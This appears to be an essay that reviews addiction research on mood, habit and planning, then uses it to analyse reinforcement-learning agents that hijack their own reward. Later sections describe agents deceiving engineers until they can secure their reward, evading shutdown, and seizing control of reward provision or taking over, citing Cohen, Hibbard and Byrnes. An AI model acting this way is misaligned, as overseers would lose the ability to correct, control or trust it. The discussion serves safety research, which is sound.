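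Next, some of the smokers read statements such as "I feel worthless" while listening to Barber's *Adagio for Strings*. The others read cheerful statements with Mozart playing. Both groups then chose between the keys again, without seeing what they had won. The cheerful group chose tobacco less often than before their cigarette, as people should if they are acting on tobacco's current value. In the sad group, tobacco choice did not change significantly. The eleven people in that group who had become clearly sadder chose tobacco more often than before they smoked.

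The smokers had never won anything with the tobacco key while in this sad mood, and hiding the winnings stopped them from learning during the test. A habit linking sadness to the key therefore could not have formed. The result is good evidence that mood can affect drug seeking through what people expect from a drug.

The study is weaker evidence about severe dependence, because the smokers averaged fewer than ten cigarettes a day. The researchers also picked out the 11 afterwards by how they had reacted, and such people may differ from others in unmeasured ways, such as being prone to depression. The study had no neutral-mood group.

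### Heroin pictures

Hogarth, Hardy and colleagues (2019), in *Negative Mood Induction Increases Choice of Heroin Versus Food Pictures*, tested 46 patients at a Sydney clinic who were taking methadone or buprenorphine for heroin addiction. In each trial a patient could enlarge a small picture of heroin or one of food. Patients chose the heroin picture in 39 per cent of trials at first, and in 46 to 48 per cent after reading sad statements to sad music. The 25 people in the comparison group, who had no history of opiate addiction, did not choose the heroin picture more often after the sad statements.

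Patients who more often said they used heroin to cope with bad feelings showed a larger increase, though the correlation was modest (0.29). The increase did not correlate with using heroin because of social pressure or because something reminded them of it.

The average increase is hard to attribute to sadness because the patients, unlike the comparison group, did not on average report feeling worse after the statements. Heroin choice did rise more in patients whose mood had worsened (a correlation of 0.39), which is some evidence that mood mattered. Hogarth and colleagues suggest that the opioid medication the patients had just taken may have dulled the effect. No patients did the task without the sad statements, so some of the change could have come from doing it twice. Choosing heroin in the task also meant enlarging a photograph, without the expense or risk of arrest involved in buying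 the drug.

Hogarth admits that the animal evidence for his theory is also incomplete. Stress reliably makes rats return to a lever that used to deliver a drug, but this does not show whether the rats expect more from the drug or are reacting automatically. He also mentions an unpublished experiment in which chemically induced stress did not make rats choose a drug over food more often.

### A new puzzle every day

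In most cocaine experiments, rats repeatedly press the same lever, which tends to produce a habit, whereas Preble and Casey's heroin users had to solve new problems every day. In *Are cocaine-seeking “habits” necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?*, Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2017) tested whether rats would still develop signs of addiction on a task closer to the heroin users' daily lives.

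The researchers first trained male rats to work for banana-flavoured food pellets, and 34 went on to work for cocaine, delivered into a vein. Each cage had a wheel to turn, a lever to press and a hole for the rat to poke its nose into. On each of 20 days over four weeks, the rats faced a new puzzle. In the fifteenth puzzle, a rat had to press the lever exactly four times, which produced a tone, then turn the wheel twice. If it pressed a fifth time or poked its nose in the hole, it had to start again. When it finished, another lever came out, and for five minutes each press delivered cocaine. After a 25-minute break the rat could try the same puzzle again, up to ten rounds a day.

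The rats improved at the puzzles during each day, but even in the last rounds only about 45 per cent of their responses were correct, and they began the next day no better than before. As the puzzles became more difficult, the rats had to start again more often but also worked faster. A rat that had not solved a puzzle after 10 or 15 minutes got the cocaine lever on its next attempt, to give all the rats similar exposure to the drug. Persistence alone was therefore enough to get cocaine, although the improvement within each day shows that the rats were also learning the puzzles.

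Singer and colleagues tested the rats for signs of addiction after the four weeks, and compared some of the results with tests from before the puzzles began. In one test they reduced the dose every ten minutes, so a rat had to press more often to keep up its usual level. The rats were now willing to work harder for cocaine, but their intensity, the amount they took when it required almost no effort, had not changed. In the human surveys, by contrast, intensity correlates best with dependence. Greater effort and higher intensity both count as higher value, so "value" covers at least two things that can change separately.

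After pressing stopped delivering cocaine, a free dose made the rats start pressing again, and so did the light that used to accompany each dose. The light produced about 150 presses an hour, compared with 60 to 80 in earlier experiments with older schedules.

The researchers also checked whether each of 15 rats was in the top third for effort, for enduring foot shocks to get cocaine, and for persisting when none came. Five rats met two or three of these criteria, and ten met one or none. The five had not differed from the others before the puzzles, but afterwards they endured stronger shocks than before, while the ten did not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some of the increase comes from Singer and colleagues choosing the five partly for their tolerance of shocks at the end. The 15 rats as a whole did not tolerate more shock than before. The greater effort does not depend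 on this selection, because it also appeared in the ten less affected rats.

### Which part of the striatum

According to Everitt's theory, control of drug seeking should move to the dorsolateral striatum, the outer part of the dorsal striatum, after weeks of the behavior. Singer and colleagues injected flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine, into this region in seven rats and into the core of the nucleus accumbens in eight others. The core is part of the ventral striatum and, in Everitt's view, matters most before a habit forms.

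Blocking dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core made the rats work less on the puzzle at both doses. In the dorsolateral striatum, the low dose made them work more and the high dose made no difference. The rats had been seeking cocaine for weeks, so on Everitt's account the injections into the dorsolateral striatum should have made them work less. The researchers could not firmly explain the increase, but suggested that this region may normally restrain this effort.

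When Singer and colleagues presented the work, some listeners objected that the rats might have formed a habit of solving puzzles. The researchers replied that rats making so many mistakes could not be acting automatically. Drug seeking also almost stopped when the researchers switched off the tones that marked progress, but this does not rule out habit, because a habit triggered by the tones would have stopped too.

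Outcome devaluation would have been a better test, but the experiment used it only with food. Twelve other rats that solved similar puzzles for pellets worked less when they were full. Nobody checked whether the cocaine rats would also work less if cocaine lost its value. The experiment also had no group that pressed one unchanging lever for cocaine on the same timetable, so it cannot show whether habits would have made the addiction worse. It does show that rats can become more motivated to get the drug, and relapse readily, without a simple routine for getting it.

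### Whether "high value" explains anything

One objection to Hogarth's theory is that it may be circular. We infer that dependent people value drugs from the fact that they choose them, so it explains little to say that they choose drugs because they value them. The objection is strong against the correlations between severity of dependence and responses on purchase tasks. Severity measures cover craving and taking more than intended, and purchase tasks measure how much a person says they would take, so the two would correlate whichever theory was right.

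The experiments avoid this circularity because the researchers changed the drug's value before observing what people did. If Hogarth's smokers had kept choosing tobacco at the same rate after smoking in a cheerful mood, that would have counted against the theory.

But the theory still has to explain why some people value a drug so highly. Hogarth argues that they value the relief it brings, and he lists 30 studies in which people with more depression, trauma or similar problems had more severe dependence, partly because they used the drug to cope. One of the 30 is about gamblers. Most of the studies questioned people only once, so they cannot show whether the dependence or the other problems came first. Heavy drinking can make someone depressed, and a drinker may prefer to say that she drinks to cope.

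Some users also say they no longer enjoy the drug. This is a serious problem for theories in which people take drugs for pleasure, and it is one reason researchers turned to habit and compulsion. Hogarth's theory is compatible with these reports because people can value a drug for relief even when it gives them no pleasure. Aiden, the San Francisco fentanyl user who seldom felt euphoric, still had good reason to buy fentanyl because it controlled his pain and withdrawal.

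Another possibility is that wanting a drug and liking it are separate, so that a person can want it more and more without enjoying it more. Singer and colleagues tentatively suggest that this happened to their rats, which worked harder for cocaine but didn't take more of it when it took little effort to get. On either explanation, a user's report that he doesn't enjoy heroin is poor evidence that he seeks it automatically.

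The expectation of relief may also be mistaken. Hogarth and colleagues acknowledge in the smoking paper that there is little evidence that low mood makes smoking more pleasant, though stress may do so. People could still act on a false expectation, but their learning it would be harder to explain.

### Bad moods in daily life

If low mood raises the value of alcohol, people should drink more on days when their mood is low. *Affective Factors in the Co-Occurrence of Personality Disorders and Substance Use Disorders* discusses a recent analysis by Dora and colleagues, who pooled studies in which people reported their mood and drinking in daily life. Negative mood on a given day was not related to drinking, even among people who said they drank to cope. The review suggests that researchers should think harder about how to test such theories in daily life, which is reasonable, but the finding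 remains a problem for the theory.

*Efficacy of Coping with Negative Affect via Alcohol Use* (2025) looked for the same pattern around a stressful exam. Stress did not lead people in a worse mood to drink more. During the recovery period, a worse mood was associated with less drinking.

In 2020 Acuff, Amlung and colleagues pooled purchase-task experiments and found that stress and negative mood raised demand only slightly (d = 0.14 to 0.18), and the effect was not statistically significant. When use had an outside consequence, people would take much less for free (d = 1.42). These results give much stronger support to Hogarth's claim that people respond to consequences than to his claim about mood.

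*Assessing behavioural economic demand for morphine after an acute dose* (2025) reports a trial in which people with and without childhood trauma received morphine and then said what they would pay for more. Trauma alone made no significant difference to any measure of demand, but the effect of the dose on the breakpoint depended on whether a person had a history of it. A theory in which trauma simply raises a drug's value would have predicted a clearer difference.

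Hogarth's own review raises similar doubts. He cites four studies in which people more dependent on alcohol responded more strongly to a bad mood or stress, and nine that found no such association. He concludes that the response is mainly associated with psychiatric symptoms and with using drugs to cope, so it may explain addiction in some people better than in others.

The evidence is firmer for withdrawal, a much stronger state than the low mood induced by music and sad sentences. Withdrawal increased heroin seeking in Hutcheson's rats and made opioid patients less willing to wait for larger rewards in the delay-discounting experiment. The two states may overlap, since smokers who respond more to low mood also tend to respond more to abstinence. Hogarth's theory may explain drug seeking well in heroin users who need a dose every few hours, even if an ordinary bad day does little to make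 people drink.

### Planned seeking and habitual taking

A compromise between the theories is that people plan how to get a drug but take it out of habit. The psychologist Tiffany, quoted by Singer and colleagues, wrote in 1990 that a street addict who must find a new way to get heroin every day could never fully automate that part of his drug use. Consuming the drug is more repetitive. A smoker who runs out at night has to work out how to get cigarettes, but once she has them she may light one without noticing.

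On this view, habit matters most when the supply is secure. A smoker with a full packet may smoke it with little thought, whether or not she much wants each cigarette, but once the packet is empty she has to want one enough to go out and buy more.

The division is less clear in practice. Taking a drug can also require problem-solving, since people with scarred veins, like Sonny, may need help to inject. Seeking also has routine steps, such as phoning the usual seller. It may be more accurate to expect habit in the familiar steps of both seeking and taking, and planning wherever something has changed.

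The puzzle experiment also provides no direct evidence for habitual taking, so it supports only the planned-seeking half of the compromise. The rats usually took four or five doses of cocaine in the first minute and then slowed down, although the lever stayed available for another four minutes. Singer and colleagues think this makes habit unlikely, but they did not test whether the taking was habitual.

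David Epstein, an addiction researcher, thinks that theorists are too quick to treat their explanations as rivals. He discusses this in a 2020 comment on Hogarth's paper and in a podcast episode, *Let's agree to agree* (2026). He argues that theorists disagree partly because each theory uses its own definition of addiction, and partly because people may become addicted in different ways. One person may drink mainly to quieten anxiety while another drinks out of habit at six o'clock, and a study that averages the two would describe neither of them well.

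Hogarth accepts that several mechanisms may operate at once and that they may differ between people, between drugs, and between seeking and taking. He adds that researchers do not yet have methods to separate them adequately. Heinz and colleagues point out that the brain areas that support habit and planning overlap considerably, which would make the mechanisms even harder to separate.

### Recent tests

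Newer studies have not settled how much planning survives in addiction. A 2025 review, *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion*, reports reduced goal-directed control in people with alcohol, gambling and binge-eating disorders, often in proportion to the severity of the disorder. That contradicts Hogarth's reading of the evidence. But Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that weak devaluation procedures lead researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. If a snack has not lost its appeal, a participant who keeps working for it can still be acting in a goal-directed way.

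Ebrahimi, Musial and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, found that goal-directed behaviour in people with alcohol use disorder predicted how much their intentions about drinking affected what they did in daily life. If drinking were purely habitual, intentions would not affect it.

*Impaired arbitration between reward-related decision-making strategies in Alcohol Users* (2025) offers some support for a combined account. Frequent drinkers used both model-based and model-free control, but they shifted between the two less flexibly than non-drinkers when rewards grew. A drinker might therefore be able to plan but fail to do so when it matters most. However, the study found an association, and people who switch less easily may have been more likely to become frequent drinkers.

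## A reward-hijacked agent that acts from habit

Model-free reinforcement learning is the closest thing in computing to the habit theory, and it resembles the model-free strategy in the two-stage task. A model-free agent stores an estimate of future reward, called a value, for each situation it meets. It heads for situations with high values instead of planning. *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes model-free learning as a dominant way to model addiction, but also cites growing evidence that several learning systems contribute.

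### How a value changes

Suppose an agent leaves situation S, arrives in situation S′ and receives a reward R. Temporal-difference learning, the standard model-free method, first calculates how wrong the old estimate was:

δ = γ(R + V(S′)) − V(S)

It then corrects the estimate by part of that error:

V(S) ← V(S) + ηδ

Here V(S) is the stored value of the situation the agent left, V(S′) is the value of the one it reached, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error used in the correction.

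David Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, explains the error δ using the example of a drinks machine. A buyer who gets two cans for the price of one has a positive error and becomes keener to use the machine. One who gets nothing has a negative error. One who gets the can he paid for has no error and learns nothing, though he still enjoys the drink.

Because the calculation includes V(S′), value spreads backwards. The corner where a dealer stands gains value from the heroin, and later the bus stop on the way there gains value from the corner. Redish, a neuroscientist, recounts that Wolfram Schultz's team found that dopamine cells fire in response to a surprising reward but not to one that a cue has predicted. In 1996 Read Montague and colleagues recognised this pattern as the error δ.

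### A drug that raises its own value

Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expected it. The neuroscientist built a theory of addiction on this fact (Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, 2004). If dopamine carries the error, a drug should produce an error that learning can never remove. He added a term D for the drug's effect:

δ = max[γ(R + V(S′)) − V(S) + D, D]

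Suppose a dose is worth a reward of 1, D is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.5. For simplicity, we ignore delay and assume that nothing of value follows the dose. An ordinary reward of 1 is shown for comparison.

| Times received | Error, ordinary reward | Value afterwards | Error, drug | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
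| 4 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 10.75 |

The ordinary reward's value settles at 1, but the drug's value keeps rising by 0.1 with each further dose, without limit. This growth depends on the "max" in the formula, which keeps the error from falling below D. Without it, the drug's value would settle at 1.2, as if the drug were a slightly larger ordinary reward. Redish's simulations used a D of 0.025, which would make the steady growth eight times slower at the same learning rate.

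An agent in this model can still turn the drug down. Its chance of choosing the drug depends on how the drug's value compares with the alternative's, so it will tend to choose a large enough alternative, as Carl Hart's participants did when offered $20. Redish predicted that vouchers would work best early in addiction, before the drug's value had grown. He thought it "highly unlikely" that values in a real brain grow without limit. When he made dopamine 1 per cent less effective after each dose, the values stayed finite and the simulations otherwise behaved much the same.

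### The blocking test

When a tone already predicts food perfectly and an experimenter starts switching on a light with it, animals learn little about the light, because the tone leaves no error to learn from. Psychologists call this blocking. Redish's model predicts that animals would learn about the light if the reward were a drug, because the error would never disappear. With the numbers in the table, the light would gain 0.1 per dose and be worth 1 after ten doses.

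Redish's model predicts that blocking should not occur with cocaine, but Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, found that it occurred as usual. An experiment by Marks and colleagues (2010) also went against the model. Rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then had only one lever, which gave smaller doses. The model predicts that this lever should keep gaining value, since every dose adds some, but the results did not fit.

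Redish's defence is that most animals that take drugs do not become addicted. In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) tested rats for blocking with food and with nicotine. All the rats showed blocking with food. Most also showed it with nicotine, but those that responded most strongly to nicotine did not, as the model predicts.

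With this, the model can still describe a minority of animals, but the reasoning behind it is weaker. Cocaine raises dopamine in every rat that takes it, so on the original argument no rat should show blocking. If only some rats fail to show blocking, the drug's chemistry cannot be the whole cause. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) changes the model so that long-term drug use raises the level of reward the brain treats as normal, and this version predicts blocking with cocaine.

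Rats' preference for sweet water is a further problem. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* notes that cocaine raises dopamine in the ventral striatum far more than sweet drinks do, yet the rats chose the sweet drink over cocaine. When rats have only one lever, however, they press it more times for cocaine than for saccharin. An agent that stores a single value for each reward cannot easily produce both results. Redish suggests that the one-lever test measures habit and the choice test measures planning.

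### A snake and two kinds of fruit

Vahid Behzadan, Roman Yampolskiy and Arslan Munir borrowed this model to study reward hijacking in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In the video game Snake, the player steers a constantly moving snake that dies if it hits a wall or itself. On the researchers' 64-square board, the snake began four squares long, and each seed it ate earned 20 points and lengthened it by one square. They added a "drug" fruit that earned more points but lengthened the snake much faster.

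In the strongest version, the drug earned 120 points and lengthened the snake by eight squares. A snake that filled the 60 free squares by eating seeds would score 1,200 points, while one that ate only drugs would run out of room at about 900. The drug therefore earned more points immediately but fewer over the whole game. The agents learned by Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that stores a value for each action in each situation.

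Agents in a game where the drug had no effect scored highest. Those in the two drug versions settled at lower scores and ate slightly, but not significantly, more drugs than seeds. The researchers suggested that these agents were stuck in a mediocre strategy, which more exploration might fix.

This is weak evidence of addiction. The drug was only a larger ordinary reward, with nothing like Redish's D, so its value could not grow without limit. The researchers derived a condition that would guarantee addictive behaviour, (k − 1)/γ > 60, where k is the drug's reward as a multiple of a seed's. They reported that their strongest version met this condition, but with its values of k = 6 and γ = 0.9, the left side is only about 5.6. Since a snake cannot stop moving, the game also could not show whether a hijacked agent would sit idle.

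### Agents that could have stopped

Later experiments let agents stop taking the drug. Prasad's *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) placed a "drug tile" in a grid world, opposite the goal. The tile gave a bonus on every visit, while the goal gave a reward only once. Small bonuses had almost no effect. With the largest bonus, the agent spent about 76 per cent of its time on the tile and gave up the goal.

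Prasad repeated the test in a three-dimensional world and compared the drug with a penalty for movement, meant to imitate depression. Agents with the highest penalty stopped moving forward. Drug-seeking agents chose to move forward in 76 per cent of actions, compared with 73 per cent for healthy agents. This is some evidence that hijacking and idleness are separate failures, though an agent pushing against a wall would also count as moving forward. The bonus was also part of the reward, so the agents were doing what their training rewarded.

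When Prasad removed the bonus and continued training, the agents stopped visiting the tile. Agents that had learned to avoid a danger mostly kept avoiding it after it was gone, because they never went back to check. A drug seeker keeps returning to the source, so it soon encounters evidence that the source has failed.

Metoyer found a clearer case of pointless activity. Picking up the key relieved one of the agent's artificial needs, and some agents learned to drop the key and pick it up again. In recorded games, these agents averaged between 137 and 184 pick-up attempts and never reached the goal within the 640 steps allowed. They earned an average of −0.94 per game, whereas the best routes to the goal earned at least 0.97. In a second game, agents repeated pick-ups early in training, but almost all of them later stopped.

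Metoyer also tested whether penalizing each reset would help the agents that could reset their needs directly. With a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 agents could do the task, but a penalty of 0.1 restored the ability in all 20.

### When the source is blocked

*The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a test of how an agent adapts when a source of reward becomes less valuable, drawing on neuroscientists' tests of planning in animals and people. In the version described in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), an agent learns that one destination gives a reward of 4 and another gives 2. The first destination's reward then drops to 1, and the agent gets new experience only near that destination. The test is whether it now heads for the second destination from everywhere else.

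The first destination can stand for a hijacked reward source and the second for the agent's proper task. Suppose the source lies at the end of a corridor with three stages, each with a stored value of 4, and the agent chooses between source and task only at the entrance. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no discount, the value at the entrance is still 4 after two poor payoffs, because the drop in value moves back only one stage per trip. Over the next five trips the entrance value falls to 3.6, 3.1, 2.5, 2.03 and 1.7, so the agent makes seven trips to the failed source before it turns to its task.

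A long history of hijacking delays the switch to an alternative by only a few attempts. The drug in the earlier table is worth 10.75 after 100 doses. If the doses then stop, each failed attempt halves that value, so after four attempts it is 0.67, below an alternative worth 0.9. A source worth 1 would fall below the alternative after one attempt. Because the agent stops after some failures, its behavior fits a habit rather than a compulsion.

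An agent like this would repeat whatever had produced reward and neglect its task. It would look busy if getting the reward took a long series of steps, but if one command was enough, it would issue that command repeatedly and might look idle to an engineer watching it.

A habit-driven agent would handle a new obstacle badly. Its table of values has no entry for an action it has never tried, so it would keep failing or try things at random. Redish's model avoids this difficulty by treating everything a person does to get a drug as one "action", because addicts "have very flexible methods of finding drugs". He later wrote that someone who robs a shop for drug money is not acting from a well-practised habit. The ingenuity of dependent people therefore does not show that a habit-driven machine would be ingenious.

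An agent that acts from habit would also not guard its reward source against a threat it had never encountered, but it could learn to do so by trial and error. If engineers repeatedly cut off the reward and some accidental action restored it, temporal-difference learning would raise the value of that action. The engineers would then be training the agent to get around them, so it would be safer to block the source properly the first time.

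All this assumes that learning continues. Engineers often freeze a system's parameters before they put it to use, and an agent whose values no longer change would never learn that its source had failed. It might keep going back to the source, much as a compulsive user does, until someone retrained it or switched it off.

### Model-free training can produce planning

The prediction that the agent will be rigid is most reliable for small systems that store their values in a table. "Model-free" means that engineers train an agent without giving it a separate model of the world to plan with. A large neural network trained this way may still develop its own internal model because planning earns more reward. According to the online essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, planning in a model-free agent "might or might not happen", depending on the details of the network.

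*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an agent that apparently learned to plan through model-free reinforcement learning. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily trap them against a wall. Its internal activity contained what looked like plans for moving the boxes. It planned forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it changed plans that were infeasible or conflicted with one another. It also formed plans in kinds of puzzles it had not seen in training. The researchers designed the example puzzles to make plans easy to see, so the examples do not show how often the agent planned.

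Engineers cannot tell from the training method whether a hijacked agent would adapt if its source of reward were blocked. They could block the source in a safe test and see whether the agent changed course at once, as experimenters do with a rat when they devalue its food. *The LoCA Regret* presents its test as a way to identify planning, but *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) cautions that the score shows whether an agent adapts and little about how. For someone trying to shut off a hijacked reward, whether the agent adapts matters more than how it does so.

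## A reward-hijacked agent that plans

A habit-driven agent finds out that its reward source has failed when it goes back and gets nothing. An agent that predicts the consequences of its actions could foresee that next week engineers would repair the fault that supplies its reward. It could then act to make the repair less likely, even in a way it had never tried. Isaac, in Los Angeles, did something similar when he kept a backup seller in case he lost his main one. Whether an agent would do this depends on how much it values a more secure supply.

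### What a safer supply is worth

Suppose an agent has hijacked its reward and receives the maximum of 1 at every step. After each step there is a chance h that it loses the source for good, because somebody fixes the fault or the machine breaks down. As before, γ is the discount on later rewards. The value V of the agent's position is the reward it gets now plus the discounted value of carrying on if the source survives:

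V = 1 + γ(1 − h)V, so V = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))

The table compares a far-sighted agent (γ = 0.999) with a short-sighted one (γ = 0.9). It also shows each agent's "acceptable risk" when it can try to seize complete and permanent control of the source, but a failed attempt ends its reward at once. The acceptable risk is the highest chance of failure at which trying is still worthwhile.

| Chance of losing the source at each step | Value, far-sighted | Acceptable risk, far-sighted | Value, short-sighted | Acceptable risk, short-sighted |
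|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500 | 50% | 9.91 | 0.9% |
| 0.0001 | 909 | 9% | 9.99 | 0.09% |
| 0.00001 | 990 | 1% | 10.00 | 0.009% |

Cutting the risk from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the far-sighted agent's value from about 500 to 909, but the short-sighted agent's only from 9.91 to 9.99. The far-sighted agent would go without reward for nearly 300 steps to get this cut, while the short-sighted agent would not go without it for even one.

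How far-sighted an agent is depends on how long each step lasts. With a discount factor γ of 0.999, rewards more than a few thousand steps away count for almost nothing. An agent that takes one step a second would therefore care mostly about the next hour and have little reason to plan for next year's electricity supply.

The calculation also leaves out how little reward a software agent might give up to protect the source. If an altered reward stays altered, the agent loses nothing while it works on something else, so even the short-sighted agent would gain slightly by protecting the source.

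Getting caught is a more serious risk. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step for honest work, with a 0.0001 chance per step of being shut down anyway. If it hijacks its reward openly, it gets 1 per step, but engineers have a one in ten chance of noticing and stopping it after each step. For the short-sighted agent, open hijacking is worth 5.3 and honest work 5.0, so it hijacks and probably gets caught within a few steps. For the far-sighted agent, open hijacking is worth about 10 and honest work 455, so it does better by working honestly until it can take the source safely. Andrew, the New York user who stole before he became ill because people in withdrawal got caught, reasoned similarly.

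### Would a planner start?

A planning agent might also foresee what hijacking would do to it and avoid it. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, writes that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he values his health and his wife, and he predicts that addiction would stop him valuing them. He proposes building AI systems whose goals refer to their model of the world instead of a reward signal. Such a system would use its current goals to judge any plan to tamper with itself.

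Tomasik (2014) makes much the same argument and adds that simple learners would be too limited to do much harm. His example is a light-seeking robot that ends up pressed against a lightbulb forever. More capable systems, he argues, would mostly see that faking success would leave their goals unmet. But he calls his argument speculative, and he expects such systems to gather computing power and protect themselves, because both help with almost any goal. So a planner that refuses to hijack its reward could still be dangerous.

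Both arguments depend on what the agent's goal is. Hibbard accepts Ring and Orseau's 2011 result that agents built to maximise observed reward would choose to use a "delusion box", an imagined device that lets them raise the reward they observe. For those agents, the reward is the goal, so they lose nothing they value by tampering with it.

Hibbard's protection also works only if the choice comes before the first dose. Many nineteenth-century opium users started on medical advice and did not decide to become dependent. Similarly, an agent that keeps learning might accidentally find a way to raise its reward and then change what it pursues.

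### The camera and the box

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) give the most detailed argument that a capable planner would take control of its reward. They reason that an agent that learns its goal from rewards cannot tell whether that goal is the rewards themselves or what they stand for.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains this with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits both the theory that reward equals the number on the box and the theory that it equals the number the camera reads. The agent can find out which is right by holding a paper with a different number in front of the camera. The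 reward follows the paper, so the agent learns that it should control the camera instead of improving the world.

The conclusion that such an agent would take over from people depends on six assumptions, and Cohen describes cases in which most of them would fail.

| What the agent must do | Where this might fail |
|---|---|
| Guess where its reward comes from at least as well as people could | A system trained for one narrow task may never need to ask |
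| Plan rationally and see the value of testing its guesses | Engineers could build an agent that plans differently, and Cohen has designed one |
| Find the camera theory about as plausible as the box theory | For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
| Run the test cheaply | For a short-sighted agent, the test takes up much of the time it cares about |
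| Have some way of taking control from people | An agent may have too few possible actions |
| Beat weaker opponents whenever winning is possible | An agent may be only slightly more capable than the people opposing it |

Cohen thinks small-scale tampering would be a poor plan because people would notice and switch the agent off. The agent would need enough power to stop anyone from interfering, and more power would always make its reward safer. It would act even to cut the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, for example by building a defence against comets.

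That last step needs more than a long time horizon. With γ at 0.999, cutting the per-step risk from one in a million to one in ten million adds about 0.9 to the agent's value, which is less than the reward from a single step. The agent would build the comet defence only if it discounted the future far less, or if it gave up no reward by doing the work. Cohen assumes something like the second, since his agent has no other use for its time or energy, but a heroin user with a month's supply would still want to sleep, eat and see friends.

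The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* compares Cohen's agent to a heroin addict, except that the reward would not impair its thinking. It would keep planning well, and might use so much energy to protect its sensors that people had none left to grow food. This comparison is better than the passive "super-junkie", but the evidence on heroin users does not support the idea of endless effort to get the drug, since clinic patients mostly seek it less.

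Other writers object that reward only shapes an agent during training, so the trained agent need not care about it or know it exists. In the interview, the host compares this to breeding from the dog that does a trick best, without giving any dog a treat. Cohen replies that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and that it could tamper with whatever it observes. The reply is convincing for agents that must work out their goal as they go, but weaker for a system that engineers train once and then freeze, unless training has already taught it to look for a score.

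### Addicts as a model of deceptive machines

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner compare addicts with machines in more detail, in an essay that draws on Mir-Montazeri's work as a doctor on a psychiatric ward. They describe Dave, a homeless heroin user who returns to his family in tears, asks to sleep on the couch, and leaves a few days later with their money and valuables. Dave is a composite of several patients, with details changed for confidentiality.

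Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner argue that addicts come close to the single-minded optimiser that AI researchers worry about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed five aims that would help an agent with almost any final goal, and they find three of these in addicts: acquiring resources, improving their methods, and protecting their goal from change. They think addicts probably protect their goal unintentionally, because drug users tend to spend time with other users.

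Their account of deception is the strongest part of the comparison. An addict needs shelter, money or a prescription from people who will refuse if they know what he wants, so he acts as if he shares their aims until he gets what he needs. They note that addicts seem to lie only when they can gain by it. Research on self-reports supports this, since drug users mostly tell the truth when an answer cannot harm them. An AI that needed its engineers' cooperation would have the same incentive to appear to share their aims.

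"Single-minded" fits dependent people less well, since many cocaine users accepted money or vouchers instead of the drug. Many dependent people also enter treatment to try to change their goal rather than protect it. Mir-Montazeri met her patients on a ward, often when they needed something from her, so she probably saw more deception than their friends did.

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner acknowledge that addiction gradually weakens a person's thinking, which limits the harm he can do, and that an AI would have no such limit. They suggest imitating this decline by giving an AI less computing power as its total reward grows. But a planning agent would have a reason to get around that rule, as it would with any other threat to its supply.

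Dependent people are probably limited more by their need for frequent doses than by a decline in ability. William Halsted kept doing demanding work while taking morphine, and many street users plan well every day. But someone who needs a dose by evening can hardly spend a year preparing to control the heroin supply. Software with a hijacked reward might not have that deadline, so it could wait for a good opportunity.

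### Holding the only button

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes imagines an engineer who deliberately uses an AI's dependence. The engineer connects the reward to a physical button and presses it a few times while the AI watches, which Byrnes compares to a few hits of an addictive drug. The engineer then offers to press the button again whenever the AI does as it is told.

In one example, the engineer gives the AI $100,000 and promises to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion. He waits a year before pressing it so that lawyers and accountants can look for fraud. Byrnes expects such an AI to plan from the start, just as a person who has had one good meal at a restaurant can find the way back by an unfamiliar bus route. It would not need the thousands of repetitions it takes to form a habit.

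Byrnes calls this a terrible plan, because once the AI could seize the button or manipulate the engineer, it would. It would probably also want to get rid of anyone who might interfere. In the table's terms, the plan works while the AI's chance of being caught is above the risk it would accept. Engineers can raise that chance with better security, but it falls as the AI becomes more capable.

Using one such AI to guard another might not help. Byrnes considers having two copies criticise each other's proposals, but points out that both would gain from getting control of the buttons. Cohen similarly argues that AI guards would have no reason to refuse an offer of maximum reward for ever.

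One reader objected that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or want a better drug, so a clever AI might remove or redirect its craving for the button. Byrnes answered that people want to stop because they have other drives that compete with the drug. His plan would remove those drives from the AI first, leaving an engineer only the button to offer it. This is a good answer to the point about wanting to stop, but it describes an agent unlike almost any dependent person, since even heavy users care about friends, pride or a warm place to sleep.

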